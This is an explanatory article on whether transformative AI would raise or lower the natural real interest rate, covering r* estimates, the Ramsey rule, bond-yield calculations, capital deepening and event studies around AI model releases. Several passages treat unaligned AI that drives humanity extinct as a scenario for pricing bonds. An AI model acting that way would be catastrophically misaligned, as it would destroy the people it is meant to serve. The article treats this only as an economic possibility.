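# Will transformative AI raise or lower the natural real interest rate (r*)?

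## What is the natural real interest rate, and where does it stand?

The natural real interest rate, or r* ("r-star"), is the inflation-adjusted short-term interest rate that would prevail in an economy producing at its full potential with stable inflation. Some economists call it the neutral rate. Nobody can observe r* directly, but central bankers use estimates of it to judge whether their interest rates are stimulating or restraining the economy, and finance ministries need those estimates to work out how much debt they can afford.

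Economists disagree about which way advanced AI would move r*. Much of the argument concerns transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect rivals that of the industrial revolution. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that its approach would raise long-term real interest rates, whether people expected it to bring very fast growth or human extinction. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), sees AI as a force that holds down costs and inflation, a view that implies a lower r*, according to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*

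A real interest rate is an interest rate minus expected inflation. A saver who earns 5% in a year when prices rise by 2% can buy about 3% more. The US government sells bonds called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a real interest rate. The ten-year TIPS yield was 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), in a week when an ordinary ten-year Treasury bond yielded 5.07%. The gap of a little over two percentage points is roughly the annual inflation that investors expect over the decade.

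### Saving and investment

Economists also define r* as the rate that balances the supply of saving with the demand for funds to invest (St. Louis Fed, *Comparing the FOMC’s Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates*, 2026). This definition is more useful for thinking about what moves r*.

If millions of couples in their forties learn that they will probably live to 95 instead of 85, they will save more each month. More saving is then available to borrowers at any given interest rate, so r* falls. By contrast, r* rises if haulage firms borrow to replace their fleets with a new kind of lorry that would halve their fuel bills, because more borrowers are competing for the same saving. A larger government deficit has a similar effect.

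The two definitions are linked by what happens when the actual real rate differs from r*. If it is above r*, people want to save more than firms want to invest, so demand falls short of what the economy can produce and inflation weakens. A rate below r* pushes spending above capacity, and inflation picks up.

AI can affect both investment and saving. Building data centres adds to investment, which pushes r* up. Workers who save less because they expect AI to make them rich also push it up, while those who save more because they fear losing their jobs to AI push it down.

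### The policy rate, r* and long-term yields

People who argue about AI and interest rates often mean different rates. The Fed sets its policy rate, the federal funds rate at which banks lend to each other overnight, but it does not set r*, so a higher policy rate is not by itself evidence that r* has risen. On 16 September 2026 the Fed raised the policy rate by a quarter of a point to between 3.75% and 4%. In *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, Warsh (2026) attributed the increase to inflation, which had run above the Fed's 2% target for more than five years. He put core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, at about 3.2%. Subtracting that from the middle of the new range gives a real policy rate of about 0.7%. This is below most current estimates of r*, so the Fed was probably still stimulating the economy after the increase.

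The yield on a long-term bond is different again. It has two main parts:

*real yield on a ten-year bond = average real short-term rate expected over the ten years + term premium*

The term premium is the extra yield investors require to hold a long bond instead of a series of short ones. TIPS yields can also include a liquidity premium, which compensates investors for holding a bond that is harder to sell quickly.

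If investors expected the real short-term rate to average 1.65% over the next decade, which is one prominent estimate of r* for the second quarter of 2026, about 1.3 percentage points of the 2.91% TIPS yield would consist of premiums. If they instead expected the Fed to hold real rates above r* for several years to bring inflation down, the premiums would be smaller with the same yield and the same r*, so the yield alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

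This problem makes the 2026 rise in bond yields hard to interpret. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the rise in ten-year yields between late February and late September was in TIPS yields, and so in real rates. But real yields can rise even if r* does not. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September record market commentary that companies borrowing to build AI infrastructure were helping to raise term premiums by competing for capital. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reported that the economist Tom Lawler compared three models in October and found that expected short-term rates explained much of the year's rise, though the models gave different results for the term premium. Even expected short-term rates reflect both r* and the Fed's efforts to control inflation.

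### Before, during and after

The sign of AI's effect on r* may also change over time. Companies are building data centres now, and the construction uses up saving whether or not the AI ever transforms the economy. In Reuters' *Bond selloff is likely amplified by obscure economic rate* (2026), Chip Hughey of the wealth manager Truist named this construction and government debt as likely causes of a higher r*. The upward pressure from construction would fade if the building stopped.

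Expectations could also raise r* before transformative AI arrives, even without any new investment. People who expect to be much richer have a reason to save less now, because they want to even out their spending over time, which economists call consumption smoothing. Once transformative AI has arrived, its effect on r* is uncertain. Fast growth could keep the demand for capital high, or machines could make capital so plentiful that its return falls.

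Zachary Griffiths of the research firm CreditSights told Reuters that AI would raise r* in the near term and could then lower the nominal policy rate if it lowers inflation. Only the first part of that forecast is about r*, since lower inflation would reduce the nominal policy rate even if r* didn't change.

The last productivity boom is a partial precedent. Klein (2026) reports in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* that US output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years from the mid-1990s, up from 1.7% before, and that real interest rates rose. Productivity growth then returned to its old pace, though productivity stayed at its higher level. If AI followed that pattern, the faster growth that raises r* would also be temporary. A ten-year bond bought today could span the AI build-out, the wait for productivity gains and their arrival, and its yield would average the interest rates expected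 over all three periods.

### How economists estimate r*

The simplest way to estimate r* is to ask forecasters and policymakers. The Blue Chip survey collects professional forecasts of the federal funds rate and inflation for a period beginning about five years ahead, when today's shocks should have faded. Subtracting forecast inflation from the forecast rate gives an estimate of r*. Fed officials also publish longer-run forecasts of the federal funds rate, and subtracting the 2% inflation target gives their implied r*.

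Kishor studied three decades of the Survey of Professional Forecasters in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* and found that respondents' forecasts follow the recent past closely and miss turning points. Respondents raised their forecast of productivity growth to 2.5% by 2004, just as the boom that began in the 1990s was ending and actual growth was falling to 1.3%. Before 2010, forecasts of higher productivity growth tended to go with forecasts of lower real rates (a correlation of −0.54), the opposite of what standard theory predicts. Since 2011 the correlation has been positive (0.61).

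Macroeconomic models infer r* from how the economy behaves. The best known, by Thomas Laubach and John Williams, uses data on output, inflation and the federal funds rate, as the New York Fed's *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* explains. If the real policy rate is 1%, and output stays above its estimated potential while inflation rises, then 1% was probably too low to balance the economy, and the estimate of r* rises.

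Another family of models estimates r* from the prices of TIPS. Christensen and Rudebusch use four such models. Each splits real yields into expected short-term rates and a term premium, and some also remove a liquidity premium. The estimate of r* is the average real short-term rate that investors expect between five and ten years ahead. The models give an estimate for every trading day, which allowed Christensen and Rudebusch to test how r* moves around news about AI. At any one time, the highest and lowest of the four estimates are about a percentage point apart.

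Estimates of r* depend as much on the horizon as on the data. The San Francisco Fed's *Assessing a Medium-Run Natural Rate of Interest* (2026) presents a measure by Vasco Cúrdia that puts most weight on the next five years. This measure fell by nearly four percentage points in the pandemic, while a standard long-run estimate barely changed. A data-centre boom lasting three or four years could therefore raise r* on Cúrdia's measure and have little effect on the long-run estimates, and both would be correct on their own definitions.

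All of these figures are imprecise. In Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑Pandemic Global R* (2026), a model from economists at the New York Fed put US r* at 0.46% for 2024, with a 95% range from about −1.5% to above 2%. An earlier post on the same blog, Liberty Street Economics (2025), found that bond-market measures do not help to predict future real rates beyond what the macroeconomic models already contain.

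### The long fall and the partial recovery

Changes in r* are easier to estimate than its level. The same New York Fed model estimates a trend common to eighteen advanced economies, which Liberty Street Economics calls global r*. This trend fell from about 3% in the early 1990s to below zero after the 2008 financial crisis. For the United States alone, the model gives a drop of about 3.3 percentage points between 1990 and 2019. Economists attribute the fall to slower productivity growth, ageing populations, cheaper capital goods and heavy saving in emerging economies. In this model, investors' growing demand for safe, easily sold government bonds explains about a third of the fall.

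The trend then reversed. In the model, US r* rose by 1.1 points between 2019 and 2024, with a 95% range from 0.2 to 2.1, and global r* rose by 0.8. The TIPS models and the Blue Chip survey also show rises of about one point from their lows around 2020 and 2021. Fed officials raised their estimates later and by less. FRED's *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections for the Fed Funds Rate* shows that their median longer-run policy rate fell from 4.3% in 2012 to 2.5% in 2019 and was still 2.5% at the end of 2023. By September 2026 it had reached 3.2%, according to 华尔街见闻's *美联储点阵图*, a Chinese news report on the Fed's projections, so their implied r* has risen from 0.5% to 1.2%.

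A rise of one percentage point in r* is at the high end of what the macroeconomic models support. Versions of the Laubach-Williams models that mimic real-time estimation showed a rise of only a quarter to half a percentage point between 2019 and 2024, according to MNI's *R-Star Likely Rose Post-Pandemic*.

AI is one of several possible explanations for the rise, and the timing does not favour it as the main one. The TIPS-based estimates did most of their rising from 2021 to 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022. Kishor points out that professional forecasters lowered their forecasts for productivity growth in the first survey after that release and started raising them a year later. The rise is also international. According to Haver Analytics' *The Real Rate Has Turned* (2026), Federal Reserve Board estimates for eleven advanced economies are all higher than in 2019, mostly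 because the supply of government debt has grown. Faster productivity growth also contributes in the United States, but much less elsewhere.

The latest figures leave r* well above its level in 2019 and well below that of the early 1990s:

| Measure | Level | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Fed officials' median, minus 2% inflation (华尔街见闻) | 1.2% | September 2026 |
| Laubach-Williams model (Reuters) | 1.65% | second quarter 2026 |
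| Cúrdia's medium-run measure (San Francisco Fed) | about 1.5% | August 2026 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters, from ten-year bond forecasts (Kishor) | 1.7% | early 2026 |
| Average of six US measures (St. Louis Fed) | 1.43% | fourth quarter 2025 |
| Average of eleven advanced economies (Haver Analytics) | about 1.2% | August 2026 |

Long-term real yields are much higher than any of these. The ten-year TIPS yield had edged up to 2.95% by 6 December (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). By the St. Louis Fed's figures, TIPS prices in late 2025 implied a real rate of a little over 3% for the ten years starting a decade later. Some economists treat that forward rate itself as a measure of r*, but it still contains the premiums that the TIPS models are designed to remove.

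### What forecasters expect next

In April 2023 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected that the rise in real rates would be temporary. It expected ageing and weak productivity growth to bring rates back towards their pre-pandemic lows once central banks had inflation under control. Estimates of r* have since risen instead. In April 2026 the *World Economic Outlook* (2026) raised the possibility that productivity gains from AI would lift growth. The *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) said that AI-driven demand was already lifting the economies of countries that supply the technology. Faster growth and stronger investment demand would both tend to raise r*, but these statements about growth are not a new projection of r*.

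Private forecasters put r* between its old lows and its 1990s levels. According to Haver Analytics, the Blue Chip consensus is that the Fed's policy rate will eventually settle at about 3.25%, which implies an r* of about 1.25% if inflation is at target. The consensus forecasts for the nearer term have repeatedly been too low. In mid-2025, the forecast for the policy rate at the end of 2026 was about 3.3%, and by the summer of 2026 it had risen to 3.5%. In September, the Fed raised its target range to between 3.75% and 4%.

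## Why would the approach of transformative AI make real interest rates high?

Forecasters who expect r* to settle at about 1.25% are not expecting another industrial revolution. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expected one within a few decades, long-term real interest rates would be far higher than they are. They first made the argument in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, turned it into a paper that November, and were still revising the paper in June 2026.

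Transformative AI could raise real interest rates in two scenarios. In the first, AI is aligned, meaning that it does what people want, and the world economy grows by more than 30% a year. In the second, AI is unaligned and drives humanity extinct. People who expect to be far richer in 2045, or to be dead by then, have little reason to save for that year. Expecting either scenario would therefore lead people to save less, which would push real rates up.

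Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, while fast growth would raise both profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them. AI could therefore raise or lower share prices.

### The Ramsey rule

Suppose someone is deciding whether to save one more dollar. She gives up a dollar's worth of enjoyment today and gets back a dollar plus interest next year. She can only enjoy that money if she is still alive, and if she is richer by then, each dollar will matter less to her. The interest rate has to be high enough to make up for both. When growth is steady and certain, this reasoning leads to a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

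*r = ρ + g/σ*

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. Rho (ρ) is the rate at which people discount the future regardless of how rich they will be, which covers impatience and the risk of death. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution, sigma (σ), measures how readily people shift spending between years when the interest rate changes. If σ is 1, someone who spends twice as much gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar. If σ is lower, people care more about keeping their spending even over time, so expecting to be richer reduces their saving by more.

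*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) illustrates the rule with σ = 1 and ρ = 1%. Growth of 1% then gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 1% annual chance of human extinction would raise ρ from 1% to about 2%, and so raise the real rate by about a percentage point at any growth rate.

Economists usually put σ somewhere between 0.2 and 2, so the 31% figure is very uncertain. But even with σ = 2, growth of 30% would mean a real rate of 16%, and real rates never went above 5% in the data behind the forum post. Faster growth also raises real rates in models with overlapping generations or limits on household borrowing. Uncertainty and inequality can weaken or reverse this effect, because they give some people a reason to save more.

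Long-term yields could rise well before r* does. If everyone knew that growth would jump to 30% in ten years, and spending followed its old path until then, short-term real rates would stay at 2% for those ten years. Only bonds maturing after the jump would yield more. r* would rise early only if people started spending their expected wealth now. The economy would then build less capital, and scarcer capital would earn a higher return.

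### What a twenty-year bond would yield

Investors cannot be certain about any of this, so the table below shows how the yield on an inflation-protected bond changes with the probabilities they assign. The bond pays $100 in today's money after twenty years and nothing before. The calculations use the same σ and ρ, with continuous compounding.

| What investors expect | Price today | Real yield |
|---|---|---|
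| 1% growth for certain | $67.03 | 2.0% |
| 10% chance that growth jumps to 30% after year 10 | $60.70 | 2.5% |
| 50% chance of the same jump | $35.36 | 5.2% |
| The jump for certain | $3.69 | 16.5% |
| 10% chance of extinction within the 20 years | $60.33 | 2.5% |

If growth stays at 1%, people will spend about 22% more in twenty years than they do now, and they would pay $67.03 today for $100 delivered then. If growth jumps, they will spend about 22 times as much as now, and an extra $100 would matter so little that they would pay only $3.69 for it today. With a 10% chance of the jump, the price is 90% of $67.03 plus 10% of $3.69, or $60.70.

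A 10% chance of explosive growth therefore adds only half a percentage point to the yield. Even infinitely fast growth could not add much more, because the bond can at worst become worthless in that future, as it does with extinction. Most of the bond's value comes from the futures in which people stay relatively poor. A large probability of explosive growth is therefore much easier to detect than a small one. A half-point rise would be hard to notice when estimates of r* from different TIPS models are about a point apart, but a rise of more than three points would be obvious.

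The forum post has a fuller version of this calculation, in which Chow and colleagues assumed growth of 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives, then an 85% chance of 30% growth and a 15% chance of extinction. With no prospect of transformative AI, their model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8%. A 10% chance that it arrives by 2043 adds 0.5 percentage points, a 20% chance adds 1.1 and a 45% chance adds about 3. Much shorter timelines have much larger effects. A 50% chance by 2032 adds 6.5 points.

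The predicted rate depends little on the mix of good and bad outcomes. It rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% as the assumed chance that the AI is unaligned goes from zero to 100%. We therefore could not tell from a high yield whether investors were expecting riches or extinction.

### Do real rates rise with expected growth?

Economists have often struggled to find empirical evidence for the Ramsey rule. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) lists five earlier studies that found a modest or negative relationship between growth and real interest rates. Kishor likewise found that US forecasts of higher productivity growth went with lower real rates before 2010.

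Chow and colleagues think the earlier studies measured real rates badly. Researchers usually took the yield on an ordinary bond and subtracted an inflation forecast based on past inflation. In September 2023 this method would have forecast US inflation of 3.7% over the next year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Short-term data can also show high rates alongside low growth even if the Ramsey rule is right about the long run, because a central bank that raises real rates slows the economy for a year or two.

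They used two other measures of the ten-year real rate. One was the yield on inflation-linked bonds, such as TIPS, from 14 countries. The other was the yield on ordinary ten-year bonds minus professional forecasts of inflation over the same ten years, from a survey covering 89 countries. After adjusting for default risk, they compared changes in these rates with changes in forecasters' growth expectations.

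In the 2023 version, the slope was positive in all twelve regressions and averaged 0.53, so a one-percentage-point rise in expected growth went with a rise of about half a point in the real rate. But changes in expected growth explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in changes in real rates.

A slope of 0.53 implies that σ is about 1.9. If the slope also held for very large changes, a rise in growth from 1% to 30% would add about 15 percentage points to real rates, roughly half the increase in the paper's benchmark. There is no evidence for changes of that size. To avoid outliers, the estimate excludes observations in which expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys.

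The test also relies on ten-year growth forecasts, which have their own bias. Halperin and Mazlish (2025), in *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, used survey data from 89 countries and found that people overreact more in long-term forecasts than in short-term ones. If bond investors overreact less than the forecasters, the slope of 0.53 is too low. If they overreact just as much, the slope may be right, but real rates will predict actual growth less accurately.

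The 2023 version also describes a plan to use news about patents to test whether higher expected growth causes higher real rates, but the test was not finished. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version again finds that real rates are positively correlated with both expected and actual growth. This evidence is reasonable support for the direction of the effect but weak support for any particular size.

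### Long timelines or mistaken investors

The US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. In 2021 the British government had even sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years or investors were badly underestimating it.

They favoured long timelines because they generally trust the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all public information. If investors were wrong, anyone could make a great deal of money by betting against long-term bonds, whose prices fall when interest rates rise. A fund of long-term TIPS would lose roughly 60% of its value if real rates rose by three percentage points. They estimated that about $1 trillion was at stake across the whole US government bond market. They advised anyone who still believed in short timelines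 to make that bet, or to borrow cheaply and spend the money now, for example on AI safety research.

Real rates have risen since then. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in at least twenty years. He still thought investors were not seriously expecting growth of 30%, or even 10%, in the next decade or two. But he conceded that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they were expecting 5%, which would be an extraordinary boom.

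The rise from 1.6% to 2.75% is about what the 2023 model predicts if investors go from ruling out transformative AI to giving it a 20% chance within about twenty years. Halperin thinks efforts to control inflation are a more likely cause, and government borrowing could also have contributed. Yields at this level are good evidence that investors do not widely believe transformative AI will probably arrive within ten years. They are consistent with investors giving it a 20% chance over a longer period, or no chance at all.

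### Have bond investors thought about AI?

A price can only reflect what traders have considered. One commenter on the forum post argued that traders had not assigned any probability to transformative AI, so the low yields were not evidence of when it would arrive. Others cited the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which some forum users had been preparing for since late January 2020, while US share prices only began to crash on 20 February. Defenders of the market replied that this was when it became clear that the virus was spreading in several countries outside China.

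The main reply is that investors can lose as much by ignoring an important possibility as by misjudging it, so they have a strong incentive to pay attention. Whether they were doing so was more debatable in January 2023 than it is now. In September 2025, on the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin said that ideas about transformative AI were spreading through the financial industry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose debates with Halperin had inspired the original essay, was by then running a $1.5 billion hedge fund and expected interest rates to rise eventually. Andrews and Farboodi find that bond yields change around the time new AI models are released, though they fall rather than rise.

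Even so, $1.5 billion is less than a hundredth of 1% of the $17 trillion of Treasuries that private investors held in early 2023. A few convinced investors cannot move prices much in a market of that size. In an interview on the Justified Posteriors podcast (*Basil Halperin*), Halperin said that asset prices are roughly an average of investors' beliefs weighted by their wealth, though he finds the theory of how disagreement affects prices surprisingly underdeveloped. Bond investors have almost certainly heard of transformative AI by now, but it is quite plausible that most of them do not expect it soon, and they could be wrong.

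### Would anyone act on the belief?

Investors might believe that yields are too low and still not bet on it. Halperin acknowledges that markets are worse at correcting mistakes when the bets against them take a long time to pay off. Four years before a US presidential election, candidates with no real chance can have surprisingly good odds in betting markets, because betting against them ties up money for four years. A bet against 30-year bonds could lose money for a decade before it paid off.

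The winnings might also be of little use. One forum commenter imagined an investor who makes a fortune but has only three years of normal life left to enjoy it. Unaligned AI might kill everyone before yields rose. If AI instead made everyone rich, the bet would pay off when the investor least needed the money.

These are good reasons not to bet against bonds, but rates could rise without anyone doing so. A worker who expects to be either rich or dead by 2045 can stop paying into her pension. Chow and colleagues give the extreme example of someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year. If she borrows $10 at zero interest, she will repay only $5 on average, so she would want to borrow at any interest rate below 100%. However, such beliefs affect market rates only if people with a large share of the world's savings hold them, and most households cannot borrow at close to the government's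 rate.

Some critics doubt that expecting extinction would make people spend more. Savers might plan only for the futures in which they survive, just as a losing card player should play as if the right cards will still come, because her choices only matter if they do. If everyone did that, a 10% chance of extinction would leave the yield in the bond example at 2%. But the analogy is imperfect, since money spent today brings some enjoyment whether or not humanity survives.

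Evidence on individual mortality supports the view that people save and invest less when they expect to die sooner. Chow and colleagues cite research from Malawi, where people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In the United States, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

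It is less clear how people respond to a threat to everyone. According to the forum post, people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war during the Cold War saved less, but according to the 2023 paper, Americans who feared it saved more. In any case, nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who would benefit from any savings they still had.

### Would extra money still be worth having?

The Ramsey rule assumes that people who consume more get less out of each additional dollar. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a blog post, objects that an economy can grow by inventing new goods as well as by making more of the same ones. Someone who expects to own ten more sofas in 2045 has little reason to save for them, but someone who expects to be able to buy a treatment that adds thirty healthy years to her life might save every dollar she can.

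Chow and colleagues accept this exception, citing work by the economist Philip Trammell showing that new goods can keep an extra dollar valuable even as consumption grows without limit. In the bond example, suppose new goods kept the value of an extra dollar from falling at all after growth jumped to 30%. A 50% chance of the jump would then give a yield of about 1.7%, instead of 5.2%. In that case, aligned AI would slightly lower long-term rates, and only the risk of extinction would raise them.

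The offset would have to be very large, though. Ten years of 30% growth would raise people's consumption about twentyfold. Even if new goods made an extra dollar five times as valuable as it would otherwise have been, the yield would still be about 4.25%. How much new goods would raise the value of an extra dollar is an open question, and it could matter more to the size of the effect than the usual disputes about σ.

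Competition for status could also keep faster growth from raising real rates. If people cared only about how their spending compared with everyone else's, growth that lifted all incomes equally would leave them just as eager for an extra dollar, so they would have no reason to save less. But in the paper, faster growth still raises real rates as long as people also value comfort or health for its own sake.

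### A contest for control of AI

People might compete for control of AI systems as well as for status. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which AI takes over people's work and the income from that work goes to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when transformative AI arrives. If the shares are proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16% before the AI exists, compared with about 3% without this competition.

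In Maresca's model, interest rates are high even though households rush to accumulate wealth, which would normally increase saving and push rates down. The return from using capital in production does fall below the interest rate, but households accept this because their wealth will also give them a claim on AI labour. A loan without such a claim would have to pay much more interest to compete.

Because these are one-year rates, the contest would raise r* well before transformative AI arrived. Current estimates of r*, mostly between 1% and 2%, are far below Maresca's range. Investors may expect transformative AI to arrive later than in the forecasts the model uses, or they may doubt that wealth will decide who controls it. The result also depends on how the model treats inequality. In a later paper, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Maresca finds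 that AI could lower interest rates while greatly speeding up growth.

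## What could make AI lower r*, and do bond markets show it?

Firms borrow to buy machines, buildings and software only if these earn more than the loan costs. By making capital more productive, AI would raise the interest rate that firms are willing to pay. But firms would then build more capital, and each extra unit usually earns less than the one before. This rise in capital per worker or per unit of output, called capital deepening, could bring r* back down after an AI boom. AI could also lower r* by leading people to save more, or to put more of their savings into safe bonds.

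### Capital deepening

In a standard model, the yearly return on capital after wear and tear is:

*net return = αY/K − δ*

Here Y is a year's output, K is the value of the capital stock, α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If owners receive a third of income, the capital stock is worth three years' output, and 5% of it wears out each year, the return is about 6.1%.

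Suppose AI raises the economy's productivity once, by 10%. The same capital produces 10% more, so the return on it rises from 6.1% to about 7.2%. Firms respond by investing until the capital stock is again worth three years' output. This takes about 15% more capital and brings the return back to 6.1%. A one-off productivity gain therefore raises the return only while firms are still adding capital.

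Automation can also raise α, because machines take over work that used to earn wages. If α rose from a third to a half, the return would rise to about 11.7%, and the capital stock would have to reach 4.5 years' output to bring the return back to its earlier level. With the same workforce and technology, the economy would need 2.25 times as much capital. If the capital stock grew by 4% a year, reaching that level would take about twenty years.

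If machines could do all the work, the return on capital might never fall back. Extra capital normally earns less because there are too few workers to use it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments for very fast growth, includes a model in which investment adds digital workers as well as ordinary capital. Doubling both doubles output, so the ratio of output to capital (Y/K) stays the same however much people invest. The return then depends on how productive the technology is and how cheaply firms can add another digital worker.

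However, the owners of capital might not capture much of the gain. Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023) gives the example of Gutenberg, whose printing press did not make him a billionaire. Real returns have also gradually fallen over the centuries, despite productive periods such as the 1920s.

AI could also make capital goods cheaper, for example by improving chip design. If the price of a server halves, a firm that needs 1,000 servers can borrow half as much, which lowers r*. But if the firm responds by buying 3,000 servers, it borrows more than before. The AI boom so far looks more like the second case. In the Minneapolis Fed article *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, Horwich (2026) reports that surging data-centre investment is pushing rates up, although weaker housing investment offsets this for now.

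### Replacing workers or assisting them

*From Servers to Rates* (Melina and Villa, 2025) estimates a model of the US economy on data from 1980 to mid-2024. The model separates computing capital, such as servers and software, from other capital. AI's effect on r* depends on how easily firms can use computing capital in place of workers. In the past, this has been moderately easy. When wages rose by 1% relative to the cost of computing, firms used about 1.5% more computing capital per worker.

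When technology makes computing investment more productive, r* in this model first falls and then rises. Households initially spend less to invest in the profitable new equipment. Later, the larger capital stock raises incomes and spending. The initial fall is about 0.1 percentage points if computers can easily replace workers, and close to zero if they mostly assist workers.

US computing investment was a little over 4% of GDP in 2024. Melina and Villa simulated a rise to 4.3% or 5% by 2029. The 5% level would exceed the dot-com peak. The table shows the average effect on r* over five years, in percentage points.

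| Relationship between computing and labour | Investment reaches 4.3% of GDP | Investment reaches 5% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Computers mostly assist workers | +0.37 | +0.73 |
| Same as in the past | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Computers easily replace workers | −0.02 | −0.03 |

If AI needs people to work with it, firms compete for workers, which raises wages and spending and so pushes up r*. But the +0.73 partly reflects how Melina and Villa set up the comparison. Firms are less eager to buy computers if they also have to hire people to use them, so it takes a bigger improvement in technology to reach the same level of investment in the model. The simulations also leave out any direct effect of AI on overall productivity.

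*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a Cleveland Fed working paper, estimates that AI complements highly skilled workers and their equipment. That is closest to the first row of the table, but the same may not be true for other workers. Even the last row shows hardly any fall in r*, so a large fall would probably have to come from saving.

Melina and Villa's estimates also suggest that saving matters more. In their model, computing technology explains at most about 3% of the past variation in r*, while changes in the appetite for safe assets explain about 60%.

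### Richer savers, worried savers and safe bonds

Rich households save a larger share of their income than others do. If AI moved $100 billion a year from workers who save 5% of their income to shareholders who save 40%, total saving would rise by $35 billion. The economists Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi call this kind of effect the saving glut of the rich.

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, applies the idea to AI. In his model, optimism about AI raises share prices and investment, which pushes r* up during the boom. If the optimism lasts long enough, the economy reaches a state with much more capital, higher wages and a lower r*. If it collapses too early, the economy goes back to where it started. Caballero explains in the paper's first version that AI capital does some of the work of labour, so its return falls more slowly than usual as firms accumulate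 it. Capital owners receive most of the gains, and they save more as they get richer.

In a model by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, by contrast, automation increases the demand for capital, and savers supply enough of it only if they earn a higher return. That higher return makes the rich richer, so inequality and returns rise together. Greater inequality would therefore lower r* only if the extra saving by the rich exceeded the extra demand for capital.

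People also save more when the future becomes more uncertain, which economists call precautionary saving. It adds a term to the Ramsey rule:

*r = ρ + g/σ − v/(2σ²)*

Here v is the variance of consumption growth. The formula assumes that people dislike risk as much as they dislike uneven spending over time. With σ = 1, the new term lowers the real rate by only 0.02 points if growth typically strays two percentage points from its average, as in normal times. If growth typically strays by ten points, the term lowers the rate by half a point, or by two points if σ = 0.5.

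AI could make people save more without slowing average growth, because the risk to an individual can matter much more than the risk to the whole economy. Suppose a worker sees a 10% chance that AI will take her job next year and halve her spending, which would otherwise stay the same. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, she would be willing to save even at a real interest rate of −8%. The effect on r* would be far smaller, because many savers face no such risk and unemployment insurance covers part of it.

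The risk of a disaster that people survive lowers interest rates, whereas the risk of extinction raises them. Impoverished survivors would value their savings highly if the assets still paid out, so investors who feared that AI would cause a depression would accept a lower yield on safe bonds.

The safe rate can therefore fall while the return on capital rises. In the earlier example, a productivity gain raised the return on capital from 6.1% to 7.2%. If investors also became more worried about losing money, the real yield on a safe bond might fall from 1.5% to 1%. Investors could be enthusiastic about data centres and still want more Treasuries in case the data centres failed. Because r* is a safe rate, it would then fall during an investment boom.

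### Bond yields around AI news

Several researchers have tested the direction of the effect with event studies, which measure how prices move in a short window around news. Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Long-term Treasury and TIPS yields fell around these dates. Treasury yields fell by an average of more than 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) at some maturities, and yields were still lower six weeks later.

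To test whether this could be chance, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. In windows of 15 trading days on either side of each date, random dates produced movements this large only about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. With 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%, which is too high to rule out chance.

The results are stronger for the 17 releases that suggested faster progress. Andrews and Farboodi identified these as the releases around which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for general AI closer. Yields fell mainly around those releases. Random dates matched this fall 0.7% of the time in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one. A stricter test, which shifts the history of yields backwards and forwards against the release dates, gave 3% and 12%.

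Around the other 13 releases, forecasters pushed the date back, but yields did not rise, which is odd if faster progress lowers them. Even these releases may have been mildly good news about AI progress. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI by 2040 rose slightly around them on average.

Christensen and Rudebusch used much shorter windows, from the day before a release to the day after, and looked at r* itself. By September 2025 their four estimates had risen by an average of 116 basis points from their lows. Around 26 AI releases, the estimates fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points. News about government borrowing accounted for only about a fifth of the overall rise, and the estimates also fell around Fed meetings. Most of the rise therefore happened on days with no major news of these kinds.

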